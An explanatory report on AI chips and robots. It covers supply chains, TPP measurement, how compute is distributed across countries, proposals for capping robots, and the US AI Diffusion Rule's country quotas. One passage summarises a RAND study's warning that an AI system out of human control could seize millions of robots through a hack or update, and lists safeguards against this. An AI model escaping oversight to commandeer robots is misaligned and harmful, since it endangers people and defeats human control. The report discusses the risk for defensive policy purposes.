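# The allocation of advanced AI chips and robots to countries without chip factories

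## What are advanced AI chips, and which countries can make them?

An advanced AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 and has since followed with more powerful chips. Most countries have no factory that can make such a chip, so they depend on what suppliers will sell them and what exporting governments, above all that of the United States, will license. If the major powers one day agreed to cap the amount of AI hardware in the world, these countries would also depend on the share the agreement gave them. A handful of countries also build most of the world's robots, though they are not exactly the same countries that make the chips.

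A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands at once. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, a single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware.

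AI developers also need data and algorithms, but compute is the input that a government can most easily count or withhold. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, draw on earlier work on "compute governance" to attribute this to compute being physical. Anyone who has a program can copy it at almost no cost without taking it from its first owner, whereas a chip can only be in one place at a time. Advanced chips also come from very few factories and are housed by the hundreds or thousands in data centres that consume megawatts of power. They become outdated, too. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so a country cut off from new supply keeps its old chips but falls behind the frontier fairly soon.

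Even so, control over these chips is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Customers can also rent chips in another country over a network, without importing them.

### From design to data centre

Making an AI chip starts with design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design most AI chips. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that the designer produces a set of files describing the chip's physical layout and hands them to a factory. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, at companies with tens of thousands of employees. By late 2025, Nvidia's chips supplied over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use.

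The factory, or fab, needs machines that very few firms can build. The most complex is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and ASML in the Netherlands is its only maker. Other steps need equipment from Applied Materials and KLA in the United States or Tokyo Electron in Japan. These companies do not always build their machines in their home countries. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that Applied Materials and KLA have both been manufacturing in Singapore.

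Fabrication is the most concentrated step in making AI chips. The fab builds up the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon typically 300 millimetres across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, although it is investing heavily in Arizona and also building up in Japan and Germany. Huawei is the main exception among the designers. US export rules restricted its access to TSMC, so its Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. The gap is wider when measured in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

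An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a specialised fast memory that feeds it data and is its most expensive component. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. They ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. This step, called advanced packaging, is distinct from ordinary chip assembly and testing, which many more countries can do. Epoch AI estimates that the components for four large designers' AI chips cost about $53 billion in 2025.

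That sum covers only the chips. Before anyone can use them, a data centre operator has to add networking, cooling, a building and a great deal of electricity. Setting up the data centre is the last step and the most open to newcomers, because it takes land, power and money but no semiconductor industry.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, which in late 2025 was perhaps memory. By May 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that chip production as a whole had become a binding constraint on the growth of compute. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Because supply is fixed in the short run, a chip that goes to one country is unavailable to others, even with no cap or quota in force.

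### Countries with and without chip factories

In this report, a country without chip factories is one that cannot manufacture advanced AI chips. It may well have factories for older chips, or make machines or components that everyone else relies on. By this definition, the countries with chip factories are Taiwan, the United States, South Korea (where Samsung runs its own advanced production lines) and China, which makes lower-quality chips in much smaller volume. TSMC's investments elsewhere could lengthen the list, but not every TSMC plant can make AI chips.

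All other countries fall into the other group, so it is very mixed. The Netherlands, for example, has no plant that makes AI chips, but every leading-edge chip plant in the world depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed the large cloud companies in October 2023, the Netherlands was also the only country outside the United States where they found advanced H100 chips for rent.

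Malaysia is much further down the supply chain. It packages and tests chips, which requires skilled factories but can also be done in other countries. But its policy documents emphasize expanding chip fabrication, according to Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026). Malaysia is also becoming a host for cloud computing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that have opened or announced cloud regions there.

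The United Arab Emirates buys AI chips and hosts them in data centres, but has no factories to make them. In the October 2023 survey it had three cloud regions, none offering the graphics processors used for AI. Two years later, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) described plans for a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi and an arrangement with the United States that would let the country import up to 500,000 cutting-edge chips a year. A country without chip factories can evidently change its position quickly if it has money, energy and a supplier's consent.

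Kenya does none of these things. It does not appear in the 2023 survey, so it is one of the countries Lehdonvirta and colleagues call "Compute Deserts", where no large cloud company offers AI chips. African companies and researchers have mostly had to rent capacity in Europe or the United States, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The same study counts Kenya among the African countries with a relatively stable electricity grid, so power cuts can only partly explain why no large cloud company offers AI chips there.

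A country's place in the chain is harder to state than these four cases suggest, because companies and their factories are often in different countries. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record each country's part in them twice, once by where the supplier has its headquarters and once by where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. They add that hosting a headquarters or the work itself does not give a government control. A Vietnamese minister who wanted to redirect the output of a foreign-owned plant would have to deal with its owner, and possibly with the owner's government.

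Many of the states in this debate are called middle powers. In the plainest sense, a middle power is a state other than the United States or China with real economic or diplomatic weight, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the literature on international relations has never settled on a definition. Writers on AI often reserve the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues reject wealth as the test. They count a jurisdiction as a middle power if it hosts no developer of frontier models but its market, regional influence or rules still affect how companies deploy those models. Their definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which one based on economic advancement would leave out. Middle powers and countries without chip factories overlap only partly, since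 South Korea is a middle power with factories and many small states have neither factories nor much weight.

### How to measure a chip

Counting chips one by one is misleading, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. US export rules therefore use a unit called total processing performance (TPP). Leaving aside some legal detail, it is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

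where the speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. It enters the formula because a chip that works with numbers half as long can usually get through about twice as many of them, so speed alone would depend on which format one happened to choose. An H100 manages about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either way the product comes to about 15,800.

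Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,800 gives its value in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, or roughly a third of an H100, while the newer B200 has about 36,000, or 2.3 H100s. An allowance of 100 million TPP would cover about 6,300 H100s or 2,800 B200s, whereas an allowance of 6,300 chips would provide more than twice as much compute if they were all B200s rather than H100s. Chip numbers and compute can diverge within a single quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the compute in them doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

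However, TPP is a crude measure. It ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which both matter a good deal for running models, as opposed to training them. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has only 15% of an H100's TPP but more memory. Epoch AI's separate index, which accounts for memory and communication, shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A quota set in TPP limits a chip's processing performance but not its memory or communication speed.

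### Where the compute is, and who owns it

In the newest estimate by country, from October 2026, Epoch AI calculates that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves around 18 per cent for the rest of the world. The estimate is based on customs records and data on domestic production, which give broad coverage, but its accuracy depends on customs declarations that can be unreliable. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

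An often repeated figure for Europe comes from a different method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) lists known AI supercomputers and adds up their performance by country. Negele and colleagues use this list for their shares of about 75 per cent for the United States, 14 per cent for China and nearly 5 per cent for the European Union. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity as of March 2025. It also captured government machines better than private ones, because governments publish more about theirs. Europe has many publicly funded supercomputers, so the 5 per cent may, if anything, overstate its share. China's share is probably understated, as staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

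Electricity capacity gives a rough cross-check. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the capacity of identifiable AI data centres at 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States. Under companies' disclosed plans, the American share would rise to 73 per cent of 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with China at 2.5 gigawatts and Britain at 1.4. The Chinese figure deserves little trust. Federal Reserve staff had too little information to include China in their own chart of planned projects. The ten largest national markets would hold 93 per cent of the 2030 total, leaving 7 per cent for all other countries combined.

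In a 2023 census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford looked at which countries have any AI chips for rent. They checked the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies and recorded which chips each "cloud region", a local cluster of data centres, offered to customers. Graphics processors suited to AI were available in 101 of the 187 regions, across 30 countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a follow-up study found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions by 2025. These regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The method is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* sets out a version that covers nine providers with over 70 per cent of world spending on public cloud services.

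The census is good evidence of which countries have no AI chips but weak evidence of how many the others have, because it counts a region with fifty chips the same as a region with fifty thousand. China had more regions than the United States in 2023, 27 to 22, although none of its regions offered an H100 and most relied on a chip from 2017. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own chips.

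Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures are based on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and Epoch AI stresses that they track who owns the chips, not who uses them. Most frontier developers rent. The figures also don't track where the chips are, so chips that Microsoft installs in a Malaysian data centre count as American. The 18 per cent of compute located outside the United States and China therefore probably overstates what other countries' own companies and governments control.

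These are shares of a fast-growing total. It exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates such totals from chip sales, which it reconstructs from financial reports and similar sources, so they include some chips that buyers have received but not yet installed. Early in the year, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A newer estimate, from October, tracks the compute added each quarter instead of the total. Those additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but cannot distinguish them from a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

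Even at the lower rate, at which world additions of compute grow 2.5-fold each year, a country that buys the same amount every year would see its share of the new supply fall by 60 per cent annually. After two years, its share would be 16 per cent of what it was at the start. A quota fixed in TPP would have the same effect for as long as world additions kept growing at that pace.

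## Who makes robots, and can they be rationed like chips?

A quota on chips can be measured in TPP, but robots have no comparable unit, partly because the word "robot" covers machines that have little in common. An industrial robot is usually a fixed arm with about six powered joints that welds, paints or moves parts in a factory. Many of the mobile robots that companies buy carry goods around warehouses. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person, so in principle it can use the same doors, shelves and tools. Robot vacuum cleaners also count as robots, and they far outnumber all the others.

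Factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association in Frankfurt. The IFR also tracks sales of robots that work outside factories. Sales in 2025 included almost 250,000 robots for professional services, 117,500 of them for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million for households, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Sales of full-size humanoids, meaning those taller than 140 centimetres, were only about 7,000. Actual sales were probably higher, because the service-robot figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

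### Who builds and buys them

China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. The table gives the IFR's figures for selected countries, and the world total comes from Popa (2026), *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 (approx.) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
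| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | 7,800 | −11% |
| Mexico | 5,200 | −7% |
| France | 4,500 | −8% |
| Spain | 4,300 | −15% |
| Brazil | 4,300 | +38% |
| Canada | 4,000 | +5% |
| World | 603,000 | +11% |

About 35 per cent of new industrial robots went to countries other than the United States and China, roughly twice those countries' share of AI compute. But Japan, South Korea and Germany took much of that, and countries outside the top five shared about 20 per cent of the world total. Brazil's jump in robot installations came mainly from its car industry, and the IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was the likely cause. A country can evidently acquire robots by hosting foreign-owned factories, much as it can acquire chips by hosting foreign-owned data centres.

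It is harder to establish who builds the robots, because some foreign companies that sell robots in China also have plants there, and the German robot maker Kuka belongs to the Chinese company Midea. Chinese brands sold 195,000 industrial robots at home in 2025, or 55 per cent of the market. Foreign brands sold the other 159,000 or so, more than the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany installed combined. Foreign brands' sales in China also grew faster than those of local brands. Japan, home of FANUC and Yaskawa, has long been the largest exporter.

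China's own robot exports rose 48.7 per cent in 2025 and exceeded imports for the first time, according to customs data in Jiemian's *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter*. The exported machines tend to be cheap. In April 2026 China exported 25,375 industrial robots and imported 10,887, but the imports were worth more in total, according to Liao's *Inside China’s Robot Export Breakout*. That works out at about 37,000 yuan per exported robot and 97,000 per imported one.

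Vacuum cleaners and similar machines make up most of the headline totals for Chinese "robot exports". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s robot exports reached nearly CNY20 billion in first five months* reports exports of 10.4 million robots from January to May, mainly to the European Union and South-East Asia. Cleaning robots accounted for over 70 per cent of the value, and the average robot cost less than 2,000 yuan. In the first quarter, industrial robots accounted for 3.16 billion yuan of the 11.32 billion yuan in robot exports, according to CGTN's *China's robotics exports off to good start in Q1* (2026).

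China is much more dominant in humanoids. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Chinese companies made 95 per cent of them and Chinese customers bought about 78 per cent, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) treats the 78 per cent as China's share of shipments, not purchases. Koetsier's reading seems more likely, because a rival firm found a similar gap between what Chinese companies sold and what Chinese customers bought. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that firm's figures as 97 per cent of shipments and just over 85 per cent of demand. If Koetsier is right, customers outside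 China bought about 5,500 humanoids in six months, at least three quarters of them from Chinese makers.

Few of these machines do productive work yet. Koetsier reports that 69 per cent went to places such as laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 84 per cent a year earlier. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. IDC nonetheless expects more than 750,000 shipments a year by 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April.

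China is also a major producer of robot parts, though its share varies by part. It makes more than 90 per cent of the rare-earth magnets that give small electric motors their strength, and around three quarters of the world's lithium-ion battery cells. Japanese companies, led by Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, have long specialised in the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement, but Chinese rivals sell theirs for less. Market shares for motors and gears are less certain because the companies that make them also supply many other industries.

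### Controls so far

Governments already restrict trade in robots, but mostly imports rather than exports. The United States, which limits which chips can be exported, has so far limited which robots can be imported.

In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator, banned imports of new versions of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. The agency cited cybersecurity and the fragility of foreign supply chains, according to Chan (2026) in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. The same month the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots, according to Chen (2026) in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*.

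The widest measure, a presidential proclamation of 28 October, is also the least settled. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) followed an investigation that found imports of these goods to be a threat to national security, but it sets no tariff. Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026) gives 26 April 2027 as the deadline for talks with trading partners, after which tariffs remain possible. The government had set a related precedent in August by putting tariffs on drones and their parts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and Their Parts*.

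None of these American measures takes robots away from buyers in third countries, and they may even make robots cheaper there. An analyst whom Chan quotes expects the import ban to do little to slow China's humanoid makers, because they have a large home market and can export elsewhere. Buyers in countries such as Brazil or Malaysia might then be offered more of them. It is too early to see this in the trade figures, and the United States bought few Chinese humanoids before the ban. The outlook is worse for third countries that make robots. The July ban covers all foreign-made humanoids, not just Chinese ones, and tariffs would hit Japanese and German robot arms. FANUC and Yaskawa have already announced investments to expand production in the United States, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026).

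China's controls on materials have had a much more direct effect. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to buyers everywhere. Suzuki halted production of one of its cars in Japan, and some European parts makers shut down lines while they waited for licences. Robot makers use the same magnets. Elon Musk told investors that the rule had affected Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, and that the Chinese government wanted an assurance that the magnets would have no military use. This is the only existing control that has clearly cut supplies to third countries, and it applies to a part rather than to whole robots.

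### Why anyone would cap robots

Import bans and tariffs are meant to protect security and domestic industry, while the argument for an international cap on robots starts from economic growth. Advanced AI could supply almost unlimited mental labour, but people or machines would still have to dig ore, lay cables and assemble equipment. If robots can do that work too, labour stops limiting production, and robots can build more robots, as well as power stations and chip factories that supply more AI. Researchers at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, call this an industrial explosion. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would limit robots as well as chips.

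A very simple model brings out what the argument depends on:

robots next year = robots this year × (1 + b − w)

Here b is the number of new robots that one robot's work for a year can produce, including the work that goes into materials, energy and machine tools, and w is the share of robots that wear out each year. If w is a tenth and b is 0.2, the number of robots grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years. If b is 1.1 instead, it doubles every year. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025, with people doing nearly all the work of building them. Growing from 5 million robots to a billion would take about 60 years at that rate, but less than eight if the number doubled every year.

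The main objection is that b would not stay high, because production needs many things at once and the slowest holds back the rest. If robots did 90 per cent of the work in the whole chain and people had to do the remaining tenth, the same number of workers could support ten times the output, but no more until that tenth was automated too. Mines, permits, suitable land and the testing of new designs could also be bottlenecks. AI may find ways round some of them, and a tenfold rise would be enormous in any case. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how complete automation has to be before growth feeds on itself, and how soon it could reach that level. Today's humanoids, at half a worker's efficiency, are far from that level, which is a reason to doubt an early explosion but doesn't show that one is impossible.

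A cap on chips alone may not be enough, even though robots are of little use without software to control them. Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so countries under a strict chip cap could probably still put capable software into a great many robots. If those robots then built chip factories in secret or in defiance of the agreement, they would undermine the chip cap itself. A robot cap would add less protection against this if inspectors could detect such factories without it, and they might well manage, because chip factories are large and need rare equipment. The stronger reason to cap robots may be the military and economic power that a large robot workforce would give its owner.

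### What would a quota count?

A robot quota would face the same counting problems as robot statistics. China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Chinascope's *Huanqiu Times*, a summary of Chinese press reports. The IFR counted only 542,000 installations worldwide that year, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), and Chinese brands accounted for only about 170,000 of those in China. Exports and unsold stock can hardly explain so wide a gap, so the Chinese total almost certainly includes machines that the IFR would not call industrial robots.

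Humanoids are also hard to count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000 worldwide for the first half of 2026, but also a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. IDC's figure is 25,000. The counts differ partly because definitions do. The IFR requires a humanlike appearance and autonomous operation in places meant for people, but it does not require legs, and it excludes consumer and military humanoids. A country near its robot limit would have good reason to prefer the definition that counted the fewest of its machines.

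Even if negotiators agreed on what a robot is, they would still need to decide how much each one counts toward a quota. TPP gives the ratio between an H100 and a B200, but no such ratio exists between a welding arm and a warehouse cart. A simple count would treat a basic humanoid for $3,555, which Koetsier has also covered, as equal to the average one at almost $30,000, so buyers would fill their quotas with the most capable models they could afford. Market value would distinguish the two, but humanoid prices fell by about a fifth in a year, and a quota in dollars would allow more robots as prices fell. Negotiators could instead count powered joints. An allowance of 6 million joints would cover a million six-jointed arms or 200,000 humanoids with thirty joints each. Joints are easy to check on a single machine, but counting them doesn't measure strength, speed or skill.

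Skill is perhaps the biggest problem, because it can change after an inspector has counted the robot. If an update made humanoids as efficient as human workers instead of half as efficient, a capped fleet would supply twice the labour. Chip quotas have a similar weakness, since better algorithms let a fixed number of chips do more, but a chip's TPP stays the same.

Robots are also harder to track than chips and easier to make. Nearly all AI chips come from TSMC and end up in large data centres, while robots are spread across ordinary factories, warehouses and homes. Many companies can buy the motors, gears, sensors, batteries and controllers needed to assemble a robot, but almost none can buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make advanced chips. Humanoid production is concentrated for now. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*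 (2026) reports that five Chinese companies made 86 per cent of shipments. But this reflects scale and price in a young market, and companies elsewhere could expand if a quota limited the Chinese companies.

### Limiting abilities, or parts

An agreement could avoid some of these problems by limiting only the most capable robots. The closest study to this idea is *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It warns of sabotage in which an enemy, or an AI system out of human control, might take over millions of robots at once through a hack or a software update. It identifies the most worrying combination of features as high mobility, hands or grippers that can handle objects skilfully, and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The study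 does not propose a quota, but one covering only robots with all three features would not affect most of today's robots, such as welding arms, which are fixed in place, or robot vacuum cleaners, which cannot handle objects skilfully.

Vermeer and colleagues list restrictions that governments could place on such machines, including limits on speed, range of motion and turning force, a ban on general AI in the software that controls movement, and a rule that robots may receive updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. Another principle is to give each robot only the hardware its task needs. The update rule would also be useful for a quota, because it would let an inspector know which software a robot was running, at least if the owner cooperated.

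The features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. A machine that cannot climb stairs or grip firmly is safer, but it is less help in a hospital or on a building site. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions that would not hurt competitiveness, and they recommend that most rules depend on where a robot works. They also expect some makers to follow the wording of a ban while designing around its purpose, and they warn that inspections might not keep up with the number of robots. Limits on onboard computing have another weakness, since operators can control a robot over a network. According to the IFR, many humanoids still need a remote human operator, and a data centre could take that person's place.

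A cap on robot parts would require checks in fewer places than a cap on finished robots. Sun argues that the bottleneck in making robots is their components, the materials in them and the machine tools that make them. For example, Sun could not confirm that any American company builds grinding machines for small gears in volume. If a few suppliers of gears, actuators (motors combined with gears that move a joint) or magnets agreed to report and limit their sales, inspectors would not need to visit every robot workshop.

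However, no robot part is as good a chokepoint as the lithography machine. Electric cars and wind turbines use many rare-earth magnets, so a limit strict enough to hold back robots would hurt these industries unless the authorities checked what each buyer did with the magnets. Designers can also switch to motors without rare earths, though these are heavier and perform somewhat worse. Precision gears and complete actuators are more specific to robots and probably make better targets, but more companies could learn to make them. A limit on parts would also not affect robots already in use or updates to their software.

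The choice of which part to cap would also decide whom countries that import robots depend on. China would have to run a cap on magnets, so a company in India or Brazil would have to apply to Beijing for them, much as it may now need Washington's approval for chips. A cap on precision gears would give Japan a large say in who gets them.

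## What happened when the United States set chip quotas by country?

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published quotas of advanced AI chips for most of the world's countries. The quotas were part of a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the department, by then under Donald Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026. The quotas therefore never constrained anyone, but they are the most detailed division of AI chips among countries that anyone has worked out so far.

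American chip controls had started with China in October 2022. A year later the government extended them to other countries it distrusted, including several in the Gulf and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, thought this was not enough because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS also reasoned that the government could limit large purchases and leave small ones alone, because training the most powerful models took very large clusters of chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cites news reports that Biden's officials had consulted Trump's incoming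 team.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the United States could ration them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this to advanced AI chips bound for any country.

### Three groups of countries

The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies headquartered in these places could buy any number of chips for use there without a licence, as long as they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders. Once a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller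 also had to send this certificate to BIS.

Countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Cambodia, Lebanon, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. BIS treated Macau the same way.

The quotas applied to the middle group, which contained every other country. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* gives their number as about 120, but subtracting the other two groups from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves about 150. The middle group included Switzerland, Israel and Singapore, along with India, Brazil, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya. It also included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, among them Poland, Portugal and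 Austria.

BIS gave two criteria for the favoured group. A country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion is vague, and BIS did not publish an assessment of each country, so Polish officials could not tell from the rule which criterion Poland had failed.

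A company's access to chips depended on where it had its headquarters as well as where it would put the chips. An Indian company that wanted to install chips in a data centre in Germany could not use the licence exception available to a German company doing the same.

### How large the quotas were

For each middle-group country, BIS would normally approve licences for up to 790 million TPP of chips over the three years from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

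790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

These chips would have cost about $1.7 billion at the H100's release price and drawn around 50 megawatts at full load. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications. The cap covered the whole period and did not renew each year. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting.

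Every country had the same cap, whatever its size. India has over 1.4 billion people and Malta has about half a million, but each could have licensed 50,000 H100s. Within a country, BIS would have considered applications one at a time, each backed by a purchase order or a firm contract. The chips would probably have gone to whoever applied first, without the country's own government having a say in which of its companies or universities got them.

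There were also ways to get chips outside the national cap. A buyer could receive a small amount each year without a licence. A data centre company could apply for approved status, which BIS calls "validated end user", and then had an allowance of its own in each country where it won approval. These are the main limits:

| Limit | Applied to | Million TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders without a licence, per year | each buyer | 26.9 | 1,700 |
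| National cap, 2025–27 | each country | 790 | 50,000 |
| National cap with a government agreement | each country | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | each company in each country | 633 | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | each company in each country | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2026 | each company in each country | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
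| Approved national operator, 2027 | each company in each country | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS based the operators' allowance on the size of cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models, and set it about 12 months, or one generation, behind that size. BIS raised the allowance eightfold over two years as the frontier moved, while the national cap stayed flat. Several approved operators could work in one country, and their chips did not count toward the national cap, so a middle-group country could have more than the 50,000 H100s the cap allowed.

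Large American cloud companies had a separate route. A company from the favoured group could get a single approval, as a "universal" operator, to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could put no more than 25 per cent of all the AI computing power it owned in the middle group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits left room for few large host countries, because a company that put 7 per cent in each of three countries would have had only 4 per cent left for the other 150 or so.

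Among many other conditions, approved operators had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, guard their buildings around the clock, report twice a year on where their chips were, and open their records to BIS. They needed special permission to train a controlled frontier model on chips in middle-group countries. BIS set the threshold for such models at 10²⁶ training operations, which it expected the next generation of models to exceed, and exempted models with openly published parameters. Operators could still run frontier models and, within limits, adapt them.

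If the middle group had 150 members, the national caps would total about 7.5 million H100s, half of the world's compute in January 2026. Most of these countries would have stayed far below their caps, so the caps would have done little to limit total compute. They would have mattered for the few countries planning very large data centres.

### A data centre with 100,000 chips

Suppose the rule had come into force as planned and a company in Malaysia had wanted to build a data centre with 100,000 H100s, or 1.58 billion TPP.

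Ordinary licences would have covered at most half of the data centre, and only if nobody else in Malaysia had bought chips under licence. If the Malaysian government had given the US government assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could have doubled the national cap to 1.58 billion TPP. The data centre would then have barely fitted under the cap and would have used up the country's allowance until the end of 2027.

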